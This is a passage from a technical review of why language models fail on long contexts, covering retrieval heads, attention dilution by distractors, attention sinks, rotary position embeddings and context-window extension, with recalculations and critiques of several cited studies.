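In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that a fixed set of heads retrieves information. They apply the same copying test as Wu and colleagues but record the result at each generated token instead of averaging. Their needle is a random identifier, so the model can't guess it or recall it from training.

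In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied a token at least once, but only about 13 did so at a typical step. Lin and colleagues compared each step's active heads with the 20 that scored highest on average, using Jaccard overlap, the same ratio that Makou and colleagues used for connections. The overlap averaged 0.35. Between consecutive steps, the overlap of active heads was only 0.28, so two typical sets of 13 share five or six heads.

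Lin and colleagues then considered whether the active heads vary only within a larger fixed set. When they expanded the comparison set from 20 heads to 50 and then 100, the overlap fell from 0.3512 to 0.2106 and then 0.1236. They concluded that even a broader fixed set leaves out most of the active heads.

The reported Jaccard overlap of 0.1236 is almost as high as it could be, which supports the opposite conclusion. The maximum Jaccard overlap is low when one set is much larger than the other. If all 13 active heads belong to a pool of 100, the overlap is 13/100, or 0.13, because the denominator includes the other 87 heads.

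The calculation can be made exact. Suppose that D heads are active at some step and x of them belong to a pool of k heads. The overlap is

J = x / (k + D − x)

Since x can't exceed D, the denominator is at least k, so x is at least k × J. This is true at every step, so it is also true of the averages, provided that Lin and colleagues averaged both quantities over the same steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 12.97 heads are active at each step, and on average at least 100 × 0.1236 = 12.36 of them are in the top 100. A random pool of 100 heads would contain about 1.3 of them. The same calculation works for the other four models in the appendix.

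| Model | Active heads per step | Reported overlap with top 100 | Highest possible overlap | Active heads in top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 0.1236 | 0.1297 | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 0.0964 | 0.0969 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.1799 | 0.2018 | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 0.0612 | 0.0620 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.0606 | 0.0613 | 99% |

At least on this task, the active heads at each step come mostly from a fixed pool containing 6% to 15% of each model's heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 heads outside the pool copied a token at some point, but together they account for at most 0.6 active heads per step. A pool of 20 heads is too small because, by the same calculation, it is guaranteed to include only 7 of the 13 active heads. The top 50 are guaranteed to include 10.5.

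In their other main experiment, Lin and colleagues ran the model once at each step to see which heads were active, masked up to a set number of them, and ran the step again. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number masked rose to 20. Masking an equal number of the top fixed heads reduced accuracy less. When the active heads were masked, other heads became active in their place, including some from the top 20, but they couldn't restore the correct answer. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable.

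The way they chose the heads biases the comparison toward that conclusion. A head counted as active only if its strongest attention was already on the token the model was about to produce. Masking the active heads therefore removes the ones that had found the right token, while masking a fixed list removes some that were attending elsewhere at that moment. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong character in the identifier makes the whole answer wrong. The experiment shows that the model needs some of these heads at each step, but not that they are a different kind of head from the ones with high average scores. It also doesn't test the effect of length, because the accuracy curve comes from a haystack fixed at 5,000 tokens.

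Lin and colleagues predicted which heads would be active and showed the model only the passages those heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions exactly right with five predicted heads, compared with 39.8% with five fixed heads. With ten heads, the gap was smaller, at 28.6% compared with 28.0%.

The variation between steps still matters when comparing lengths. If the heads active for one token in a short prompt and a different token in a long one had an overlap of 0.28, that wouldn't be evidence that length has an effect, because the heads active for consecutive tokens in the same context overlap just as little. A fair comparison would use the same needle at both lengths and either match the generated tokens one by one or average over enough tokens to identify the whole pool of heads.

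### Heads that switch between nearby and distant text

Retrieval scores cover only heads that copy a known needle. Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, asked more broadly whether a head needs distant text at all. They defined a local window as the first 16 tokens of the context plus the most recent 112. The window includes the first tokens because many heads attend heavily to them regardless of the text. A head counts as local for a particular query if more than a chosen share of its attention, such as 60%, falls within the window.

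Some heads in Llama-3-8B were local for over 95% of queries, others were local for less than half, and a third group switched between nearby and distant text depending on the query. Donhauser and colleagues measured how many heads they could restrict to the local window without hurting performance on long-context tasks. They could restrict about 60% with a fixed choice of heads, and up to 90% when they chose again for every query. So perhaps a tenth of the heads need distant text for any given query, but those heads change from query to query, and about 40% need it at some point.

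These results help interpret a head that seems to stop working in a long context. If a head reads distant text on a short prompt but attends only to recent tokens at turn 60 of an agent's run, the circuit may have failed, or the latest query may not require distant information. To tell which, a researcher has to ask the model the same question in both contexts. A head can also stop counting as "local" just because the context is longer, since every added token outside the window takes a small share of attention. If a head puts 90% of its attention inside the window when there are 1,000 tokens outside, that share would fall to 47% with 10,000 outside, assuming the added tokens scored like the original 1,000.

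### Heads that retrieve meaning instead of words

The retrieval score counts a head only if it attends to the same token the model writes, but many questions require a head to attend to a different token. If a document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower and the user asks who lives in Paris, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and help the model write "Yuki". The score would not count that head. Researchers have proposed other criteria. *DySCO* (2026) scores heads by how much attention goes from the question to the relevant text in realistic tasks, though this still measures only where a head attends.

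Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure what the head writes. For each earlier position j, they calculate how much the head's output from that position raises the score of the correct answer y:

φⱼ = αⱼ × (u · W vⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j, vⱼ is the value vector there, W is the head's output transformation, and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of y. They add up φ over the needle and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text. In their illustration, one head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki". Another puts only 0.08 there but adds 1.3. Their method chooses the second head, whereas a score based on attention would choose the first.

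Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a set of questions that share few or no words with the relevant sentence. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest contribution scores reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating the 50 ranked highest by Wu and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.292. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching. The top ten under this ranking included only two of the top ten by contribution score in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, so they treat the chosen heads as important collectively, not individually.

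Gema and colleagues tested whether removing heads hurts performance simply because those heads were chosen for supporting the right answer, a concern similar to the problem with Lin and colleagues' masking. They ablated heads that also supported the right answer but drew that support mainly from text outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. Removing the top heads left the models' factual knowledge and simple arithmetic intact.

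Contribution-based scores don't always outperform attention-based ones. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' attention-based score hurt performance more in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models. The contribution-scored heads also mattered for literal copying in five of the six models tested, so the two groups of heads are not cleanly separate. Gema and colleagues found the contribution-scored heads by pooling contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so the evidence that retrieval heads persist after context extension doesn't yet cover them.

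Exact copying and retrieval of meaning may fail separately. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept-level ones, which copy the meaning of whole words. The token-level heads are essential for reproducing nonsense strings, while the concept-level heads handle tasks such as translating a word. With the token-level heads ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. If length weakened only the token-level heads, an agent might still follow the sense of an early instruction but get a file path or commit hash wrong, and a test that accepts paraphrases would miss the failure.

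## How attention dilution weakens an intact circuit

A retrieval head can attend to the right token more than to any other and still read little from it, because every added token takes a share of the head's attention. The head may rank the tokens as it did on a short prompt, but it passes a weaker signal to the rest of the circuit.

### How attention on one token falls with length

Suppose a head gives one relevant token a score of s and each of N competing tokens a score of s − D. The difference D is the logit margin. The attention weight on the relevant token is then

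A = e^s / (e^s + N·e^(s − D)) = 1 / (1 + N·e^(−D))

With a margin of 6, the relevant token gets about 400 times as much attention as any single competitor. That is enough for it to get most of the attention in a sentence, but an agent's context can contain thousands of competitors, which together can get more attention than the relevant token.

| Competing tokens | Attention on the relevant token when D = 6 | Margin needed to keep attention at 0.95 |
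|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 5.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 14.5 |

To give attention A to its target over N competitors, a head needs a margin of ln N + ln(A / (1 − A)), so each doubling of N adds about 0.69 to the margin needed. With 2,000 competitors, the head writes less than a fifth of the signal it wrote with 20. A circuit with several stages can lose signal at each stage.

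Competing tokens don't all have the same attention score, and a few with scores close to the relevant token's can cause most of the dilution. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that if m tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, it receives at most 1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ)) of the attention, however low the others score. About 250 tokens that tie with the relevant token reduce its attention as much as 100,000 tokens that score 6 lower.

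Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues apply this reasoning to circuits in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). They trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. The head attended sharply to that item at the set sizes used in training, but its attention became more uniform as they repeatedly doubled the set's size. They also proved that this must eventually happen to every softmax head that reads the whole context, because a model with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary can produce only a limited range of attention scores.

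How soon attention becomes diluted depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, this gap averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. A head with a gap of 5.69 can't put more than about 7% of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. But the largest gaps in the two models were 14.78 and 32.74, so some heads could in principle put 95% of their attention on one token among 100,000. The average over all heads is therefore a poor guide to the few that retrieve information.

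### Attention and accuracy measured together

Bansal and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to find a one-line bug in a code repository and, in a separate task, a faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. They kept the error the same and added more of the surrounding code or log. The model could reason in writing before it answered.

They then tried to increase attention to the error. For each context, they trained only the matrices that produce the queries on short spans of that context, and left the stored keys and values unchanged.

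| Task and length in tokens | Attention on the error | Accuracy | Attention after query training | Accuracy after query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 512 | 0.64 | 50.0% | 0.58 | 45.7% |
| Code, 10,000 | 0.12 | 10.0% | 0.35 | 20.2% |
| Bank log, 512 | 0.46 | 36.0% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| Bank log, 2,536 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 0.41 | 14.4% |
| Bank log, 9,560 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 8.4% |

At the longer lengths, query training raised both attention and accuracy, so the keys and values still held usable information about the error. However, attention doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. After query training, attention on the faulty bank entry was almost the same at 512 and 2,536 tokens, yet accuracy was half as high at the longer length. A longer log has more entries to check, which makes the task itself harder. The attention figures are also averages over every layer and head, so they don't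 isolate the retrieval heads.

Written reasoning helped less as the context grew. According to Bansal and colleagues, this is because a generated token can pick up the relevant signal through a given head only in proportion to its own attention on the text containing that signal. More reasoning therefore doesn't help unless some step first attends strongly enough to the error.

### Why a little misleading text does most of the harm

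Near matches, such as an older version of a file, can compete for attention much more strongly than unrelated text. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested how much of this material it takes to harm performance. They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA and gave each question one passage that contained the answer. They filled the rest of the context with passages of 100 to 150 tokens and shuffled them. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer. The weaker filler was either random Wikipedia text or a few repeated sentences about the grass and the sky.

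They then varied the proportion of hard distractors at fixed lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. On Natural Questions with the repeated filler at 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total loss in accuracy. That figure would be 10% if every hard distractor reduced accuracy equally. Accuracy also fell disproportionately early for most other combinations of model and question set.

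Their explanation extends the formula for a single relevant token. If a proportion p of the distractor tokens are hard, attention on the answer passage is

A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

Here a = T·e^(−Dₑ) and b = T·e^(−Dₕ), where T is the number of distractor tokens and Dₑ and Dₕ are the margins over weak and hard distractors. The term c covers instructions and other text. Hard distractors have a smaller margin, so b is larger than a. Each hard distractor adds the same amount to the denominator, so the first few increase it by a larger proportion than later ones do.

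In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues measured margins of about 7 to 10 over the repeated filler and 2 to 3 over hard distractors. The average gap of 5.83 means that one hard token receives about 340 times as much attention as one filler token. If hard tokens made up 10% of the distractors, they would therefore receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

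For simplicity, the formula gives all tokens in a class the same score, although in softmax, one high-scoring token can outweigh hundreds of average ones. It also counts the answer passage as a single token. If the passage has 125 tokens with equal scores, a, b and c should each be divided by 125. The table below uses 128,000 distractor tokens and margins of 8.33 and 2.5, and leaves out c.

| Proportion of hard distractors | Attention on the passage, published formula | Attention if the passage counts as 125 tokens |
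|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The first 10% of hard distractors cause 97% of the fall in attention under the published formula and 88% under the corrected one. They cause only 58% of the lost accuracy in Qwen2.5, so accuracy probably doesn't fall in proportion to attention. Under the corrected formula, a whole passage can keep most of a head's attention in 128,000 tokens of bland filler, even when a single token with the same margin can't.

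### Larger margins, rescaled scores and attention sinks

Training can produce margins large enough to prevent dilution at the lengths agents use. The margins over plain filler in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are already above 6. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) also proves that idealised attention heads can keep working on longer inputs if each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. Copying a file path meets that condition, but the main proof also assumes locality, which real tasks typically violate.

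A model can also multiply its attention scores by a factor that grows with context length. If the factor is γ·ln N, the term N·e^(−D) becomes N^(1 − γD), which stops growing once γD reaches 1. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that logarithmic growth is the right rate. Each token averages over all the others if the factor is too small, and attends only to itself if the factor is too large, so information stops moving between positions in the second case. Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window, rescale scores in related ways.

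How fast the factor should grow with context length, however, depends on the scores of the competing keys. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, study random keys, some of which happen to fall close to the query. Longer contexts contain more of these near matches, and the factor then has to grow as a power of the context length. Under other assumptions about the scores, it has to grow as the logarithm of the length or as the square root of that logarithm. A single correction is therefore unlikely to suit every head.

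Rescaling also can't fix a wrong ranking. If a misleading token outscores the right one, scaling up the scores increases the misleading token's lead. Even when the ranking is right, a trained model may perform worse after rescaling. Gao and colleagues divided the attention scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.9, which raises every margin by about 11%, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors.

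Attention can also go to the first few tokens of the context, which *FocuSFT* (2026) describes as attention sinks that absorb excess attention when nothing else is strongly relevant. A sink can reduce the proportional drop caused by dilution at moderate lengths. If it scores as high as the relevant token, it adds 1 to the denominator. With a margin of 6, going from 20 to 2,000 competitors then cuts attention on the relevant token from 0.49 to 0.14, a factor of 3.4. Without the sink, the factor is 5.7. By 100,000 competitors, the sink makes almost no difference.

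Evidence on whether attention sinks help is mixed. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) finds that, among models with slightly different architectures, those with stronger sinks tend to do better on long contexts (R² = 0.38). But sinks can draw too much attention away from the text. *FocuSFT* reports that, on one 4,096-token sample from a multi-turn agent, a model with standard fine-tuning put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context. Training designed to counter dilution raised this to 41.4%.

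### Raising attention on the relevant text

If a circuit fails because of dilution, raising attention on the relevant text should restore the behaviour. *DySCO* tests this with a task in which the model follows a path through a list of connections between nodes. Each node on the path has only one way forward, so the model just has to find the right connection at each step.

In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. The retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5% at most steps, but the total attention they gave it fell sharply. Dilution would produce this pattern. However, the ranking test becomes easier to pass as the list grows, because the top 5% includes more wrong connections.

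The method adds three operations each time the model generates a token:

1. It averages the attention of the retrieval heads to estimate how relevant each earlier token is, and blends the result with the estimate from the previous step.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold most of this relevance, typically 95%, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds a constant, log β, to the scores of the selected tokens in every attention head, which multiplies their weight by β before softmax normalises it.

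At 16,000 tokens, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the full path from 19% to 33%. Rescaling all scores equally raised it to only 25%, and choosing the tokens with random heads gave 20%. The method uses no outside information about which text is relevant, so the model's retrieval heads must already have contained some of that information. On these problems, the first part of the circuit was probably present but under-weighted.

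The recovery was far from complete. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B improved from 1% to 2%, and the larger Qwen3-32B from 21% to 33%. The method boosts the selected tokens in every head, so the improvement doesn't establish that the original circuit produced the answer.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, intervened on fewer heads. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which answered the question, and found the heads that attended to it most. Using the known location of that document, they raised each head's total attention weight on it from π to π^0.1 (for example, from 0.20 to 0.85). Doing this in 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. Suppressing that attention in the same heads cut accuracy to 32%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the document.

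These heads clearly control whether the model uses the document. But with the right document alone in the prompt, the model scored only 84.7%, which is lower than its score with the boost. Some of the improvement therefore goes beyond reversing the dilution caused by the other 19 documents.

In practice, nobody can label the relevant text in advance. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two vectors for each head to increase attention on relevant text in general. One is added to the head's queries and the other to its keys. These focus directions raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1% without labels. Most of the extra attention came from the sink, so the heads had unused attention to redirect. At about three times the best strength, the vectors also increased attention on irrelevant documents, and accuracy fell to 45.8%.

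The benefit carried over only weakly to other long tasks. On the HELMET benchmark at 32,000 tokens, the best setting for each of five models raised its average score by less than one point, and for one model the best setting reduced focus instead of increasing it. At 64,000 tokens, two of the five models did best with no intervention.

### When the model can retrieve the text but still fails

A long context can lower a model's accuracy even when dilution hasn't impaired retrieval. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. With about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

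Du and colleagues tested recitation in separate runs, and exact copying might survive at a length where retrieval of meaning fails, so the recitation result doesn't quite establish that retrieval was perfect while the model solved the problems. In a stricter test, they masked the filler so that no token could attend to it. Only as many tokens competed for attention as in the short prompt, so the dilution formula predicts no loss. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy on four tasks still fell by 19.6 to 50 percentage points in Llama and by 7.9 to 34 in Mistral-7B.

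Masking leaves the facts 30,000 positions from the question, so distance could be causing the drop in accuracy. Du and colleagues also moved the facts next to the question and put whitespace before them. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral, but the models could attend to the whitespace. Neither test removed both the filler and the distance, so together they don't prove that length alone does harm. Both models encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, so masked filler placed before the facts should change almost nothing.

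Whitespace may also be a poor choice of neutral filler. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) confirms that whitespace hurts performance on the same multiple-choice questions, but finds that neutral text doesn't hurt performance on retrieval tasks, where competing content causes most of the loss. This weakens the whitespace result, but it doesn't explain the loss with masked filler, and a model that retrieves the right information may still fail to solve the problem.

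Gao and colleagues' filtering experiments also fit poorly with a simple account of dilution. They shortened a context from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens in two ways. One removed only hard distractors, cutting them from about 105,000 tokens to 21,000. The other removed only random passages, so hard distractors stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both cases. If hard distractors take most of the attention, removing random text should have helped much less, unless random Wikipedia passages compete for attention far more strongly than the repeated filler in the margin measurements.

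As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On school maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. The model could evidently still copy from the long context and solve the problem in a short one. But the new prompt removed both the filler and the distance, so we can't tell which of them had prevented the model from solving the problem directly.

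## How position and distance affect a circuit

Du and colleagues' masking experiment did not settle whether distance alone can lower a model's accuracy. Distance plausibly could, because in most current models every attention score depends partly on how far apart the two tokens are.

### How RoPE encodes distance

Most open models encode position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. RoPE splits the numbers in a head's query and key, often 128 in each, into pairs and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane:

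1. The model turns the arrow by ω radians for each token of position, so a pair at position p turns by pω.
2. It does this to the query at position i and to the key at position j.
3. The score depends on the angle between the two arrows. Both turn at the same rate, so rotation changes that angle by ω(i − j), and only the distance between the tokens matters.

Each pair adds |q||k| cos(φ + ω(i − j)) to the head's score, where φ is the angle between the pair's arrows before rotation and ω is its own frequency. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range of frequencies, from one radian (57°) per token for the fastest pair to about 1/θ radians per token for the slowest. The base θ was 10,000 in the original design and is 500,000 in Llama 3.

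The table shows what two pairs contribute when the arrows have length 1 and match perfectly before rotation.

| Distance in tokens | Fast pair, 1 radian per token | Slow pair, 1/10,000 radian per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |
| 30,000 | −0.60 | −0.99 |

The fast pair separates neighbouring tokens, but its contribution is close to random at long range. The slow pair preserves a match between query and key over thousands of tokens, though it changes too little from one token to the next to separate neighbours.

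Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that use the fast pairs. One, in the first layer, is a previous-token head. In the construction they describe, every key is the same arrow, and the query is that arrow turned by one step, so the query lines up with the key exactly one token back. They prove that a head with no position encoding can't do this. A previous-token head supplies the first step of the induction circuit. It always reads from one token away, so a longer context doesn't take it to unfamiliar distances, though dilution can still weaken it.

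Most of the norm of Gemma's queries and keys is in the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry content. They also dispute the common belief that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest attention score at exactly that distance. A head can therefore learn to attend to distant text.

### Distances absent from training

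Llama-2 was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens with a rotary base of 10,000. Its slowest pair of dimensions turns by about 27° over that length, but would turn by about 217° over 32,768 tokens. At that angle, a perfect match in the pair would lower the right token's attention score. The faster pairs go through every angle in training, but 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn in 4,096 tokens. The unfamiliar angles therefore all occur in the slow pairs, which seem to carry content.

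A larger base slows the rotation. Barbero and colleagues calculate that over Llama 3's window of 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair would make about two full turns with a base of 10,000, but makes about a twentieth of a turn with Llama 3's actual base. This postpones the problem without removing it. They prove that a head using a single frequency can't reliably attend to a target by content at every length, because at some distance the rotation aligns a wrong token with the query. The proof doesn't cover real heads, which combine many frequencies.

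*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) analyses all the RoPE frequencies together and describes two failures. In semantic reversal, a head that scores "France" above "chair" for the query "country" at one distance scores "chair" higher at another, with the same query and keys. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token barely changes its score.

Both of these failures depend on the fast pairs. Over a long window, their combined contribution behaves roughly like random noise with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of U/√2, where U measures the overall size of their contributions. If the slow pairs give the right token a lead of 6 and U is 4, the noise reverses the ranking at about 1.7% of distances. A smaller U would cause fewer reversals but make neighbouring positions harder to distinguish. Under certain conditions, one failure or the other must occur in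 a given comparison once the context exceeds some length.

Wu and colleagues measure this in trained models by taking queries and keys from a real run and recomputing their scores at other distances. This changes the distance but keeps the content fixed, whereas in an actual longer context the queries and keys would change too. Across 49 task settings, reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, and retrieval tasks with several keys were relatively more prone to insensitivity. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that models could recite a problem but not solve it, but it doesn't show that reversal caused the failure.

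They also strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads. Accuracy rose in about 63% of settings for Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by up to 25. For each setting they report the best of several adjustments, chosen and tested on the same examples, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

### Which frequencies retrieval heads use

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested retrieval heads directly by hiding a passphrase of five random characters in text from old books and asking the model for it. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the sentence containing the passphrase often enough when the model answered.

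In OLMo-2-7B, masking all 87 such heads cut recall from 1.00 to 0, while masking 87 random other heads had no effect. Recall was averaged over contexts of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, so a score of 0 means the model needed these heads at all three lengths. This is more direct evidence of persistence than a comparison of a model before and after long-context training. But the longest context was only four times the shortest, and 4,096 tokens is OLMo-2's full context window, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Because the heads were masked as a group, the result also doesn't show whether the same ones retrieved the passphrase at each length. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the 58 detected heads lowered recall only to 0.58, so other heads must have been able to retrieve the passphrase.

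Bayram then tested OLMo-2 at 4,096 tokens, zeroing some of the 128 dimensions in each of its 30 strongest retrieval heads while leaving the heads running.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall, lowest frequencies zeroed | Recall, random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the 16 highest-frequency dimensions had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 lowest-frequency dimensions in other heads from the same layers. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed.

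The slow dimensions probably matter for retrieval because they carry the content match, as Barbero and colleagues suspected, rather than because they encode long-range position, as Bayram concludes. OLMo-2 has a rotary base of 500,000, so even the fastest of the 16 pairs that make up the 32 slow dimensions needs about 118,000 tokens for a full turn. Over 4,096 tokens it turns by about 12°. These pairs therefore give nearly the same score wherever the passphrase is, and can't do much to locate it. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) relies on the same property when it selects tokens for retrieval heads using only the low-frequency part of the score.

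If so, a larger base should help the circuit keep working at longer distances. At 50,000 tokens, 13 of those 16 pairs would have turned by less than 90°. Rotation alone should therefore leave most of the match intact in a model with this base that had trained at such lengths. The only measurement beyond 4,096 tokens comes from one run on Qwen2.5-7B. With 16 slow dimensions zeroed, recall was 0.28 at 4,096 tokens and 0.22 at 8,192, so the model depended on them slightly more at the greater length.

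The slow dimensions mattered in all five models that Bayram tested this way, but a test on too few heads could miss their effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing them in 30% of the retrieval heads cut recall by only 0.045, while zeroing them in every retrieval head cut it by 0.975. The list of heads also depends on the detection method. A stricter copying score identified mostly different heads in Qwen2.5-7B, yet zeroing the slow dimensions in those heads eliminated recall.

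A needle-in-a-haystack task leaves out much of what an agent has to do. The passphrase is the only string of its kind in the book, so the head can find it by content. But an agent that has read four nearly identical versions of a file needs the latest one, which a head can't pick out by content alone. The circuit then needs usable information about order, which this task doesn't test. The task also doesn't require reasoning about the passphrase or choosing between a user's instruction and similar text in a tool's output.

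### Whether models still lose the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that language models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was at the beginning or end. This effect became known as "lost in the middle". *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no such effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions.

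Harder tasks still show a position effect. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either in the middle of the context or at the end, and filled the rest with solved maths problems, unanswered ones, or unrelated prose. With solved problems as filler at 64,000 tokens, an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, was 96% accurate when the problem was at the end and 8% accurate when it was in the middle.

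That version of the problem is mostly gone in three of the four newer models, but all four do badly when the filler consists of unanswered questions, even at 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end, middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end, middle |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 96%, 98% | 100%, 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100%, 96% | 100%, 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94%, 96% | 98%, 78% |
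| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100%, 68% | 100%, 44% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

These failures may come less from difficulty reading the middle of the context than from answering the wrong question. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position were the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. When the filler was unrelated prose, three of the five stayed within four percentage points of their end-position accuracy at every length. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear loss, of about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. For most of these models, then, the middle position reduced accuracy mainly when the filler contained competing problems. Requests that an agent has already handled could compete with its current request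 in the same way.

Researchers disagree about why models use information in the middle of a prompt less well. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this bias from the transformer's architecture before any training, while *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to the kinds of retrieval that training data demands. The bias also varied with the model, the context length and the task in studies reviewed by *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). A researcher who finds a circuit using prompts that always put the key fact next to the question therefore can't assume that it works as well when the fact is elsewhere.

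### Extending the context window

Developers often change the rotation so that a model trained on short texts can handle longer ones. Position interpolation, an early method, divides every position by s, the ratio of the new window to the old. This keeps all the angles within the range used in training but moves neighbouring tokens closer together. With s = 16, the fastest pair turns by 1/16 of a radian per token, so a previous-token head that relies on a turn of one radian no longer lines up with the token before it. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) describes the argument that interpolation makes it hard for a model to track relationships between adjacent tokens.

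*YaRN* (2023) adjusts each rotation frequency according to its wavelength, the number of tokens a pair of dimensions needs for a full turn. In the rule that *Resonance RoPE* (2024) gives for Llama models, pairs with a wavelength below 1/32 of the original window keep their frequency, pairs with a wavelength above the original window slow down by a factor of s, and pairs in between get a blend of the two. With a window of 4,096 tokens, pairs that complete a turn in fewer than 128 tokens are unchanged. A previous-token head should therefore keep working, while heads that match content over long distances get slower rotations.

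YaRN also sharpens attention. It multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1 ln s + 1, a formula that *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) reproduces. When s = 32, this multiplies every attention score by 1.81, so a logit margin of 6 becomes 10.9. If the right token had that margin over 100,000 other tokens with equal scores, the change would raise attention on it from 0.004 to 0.35.

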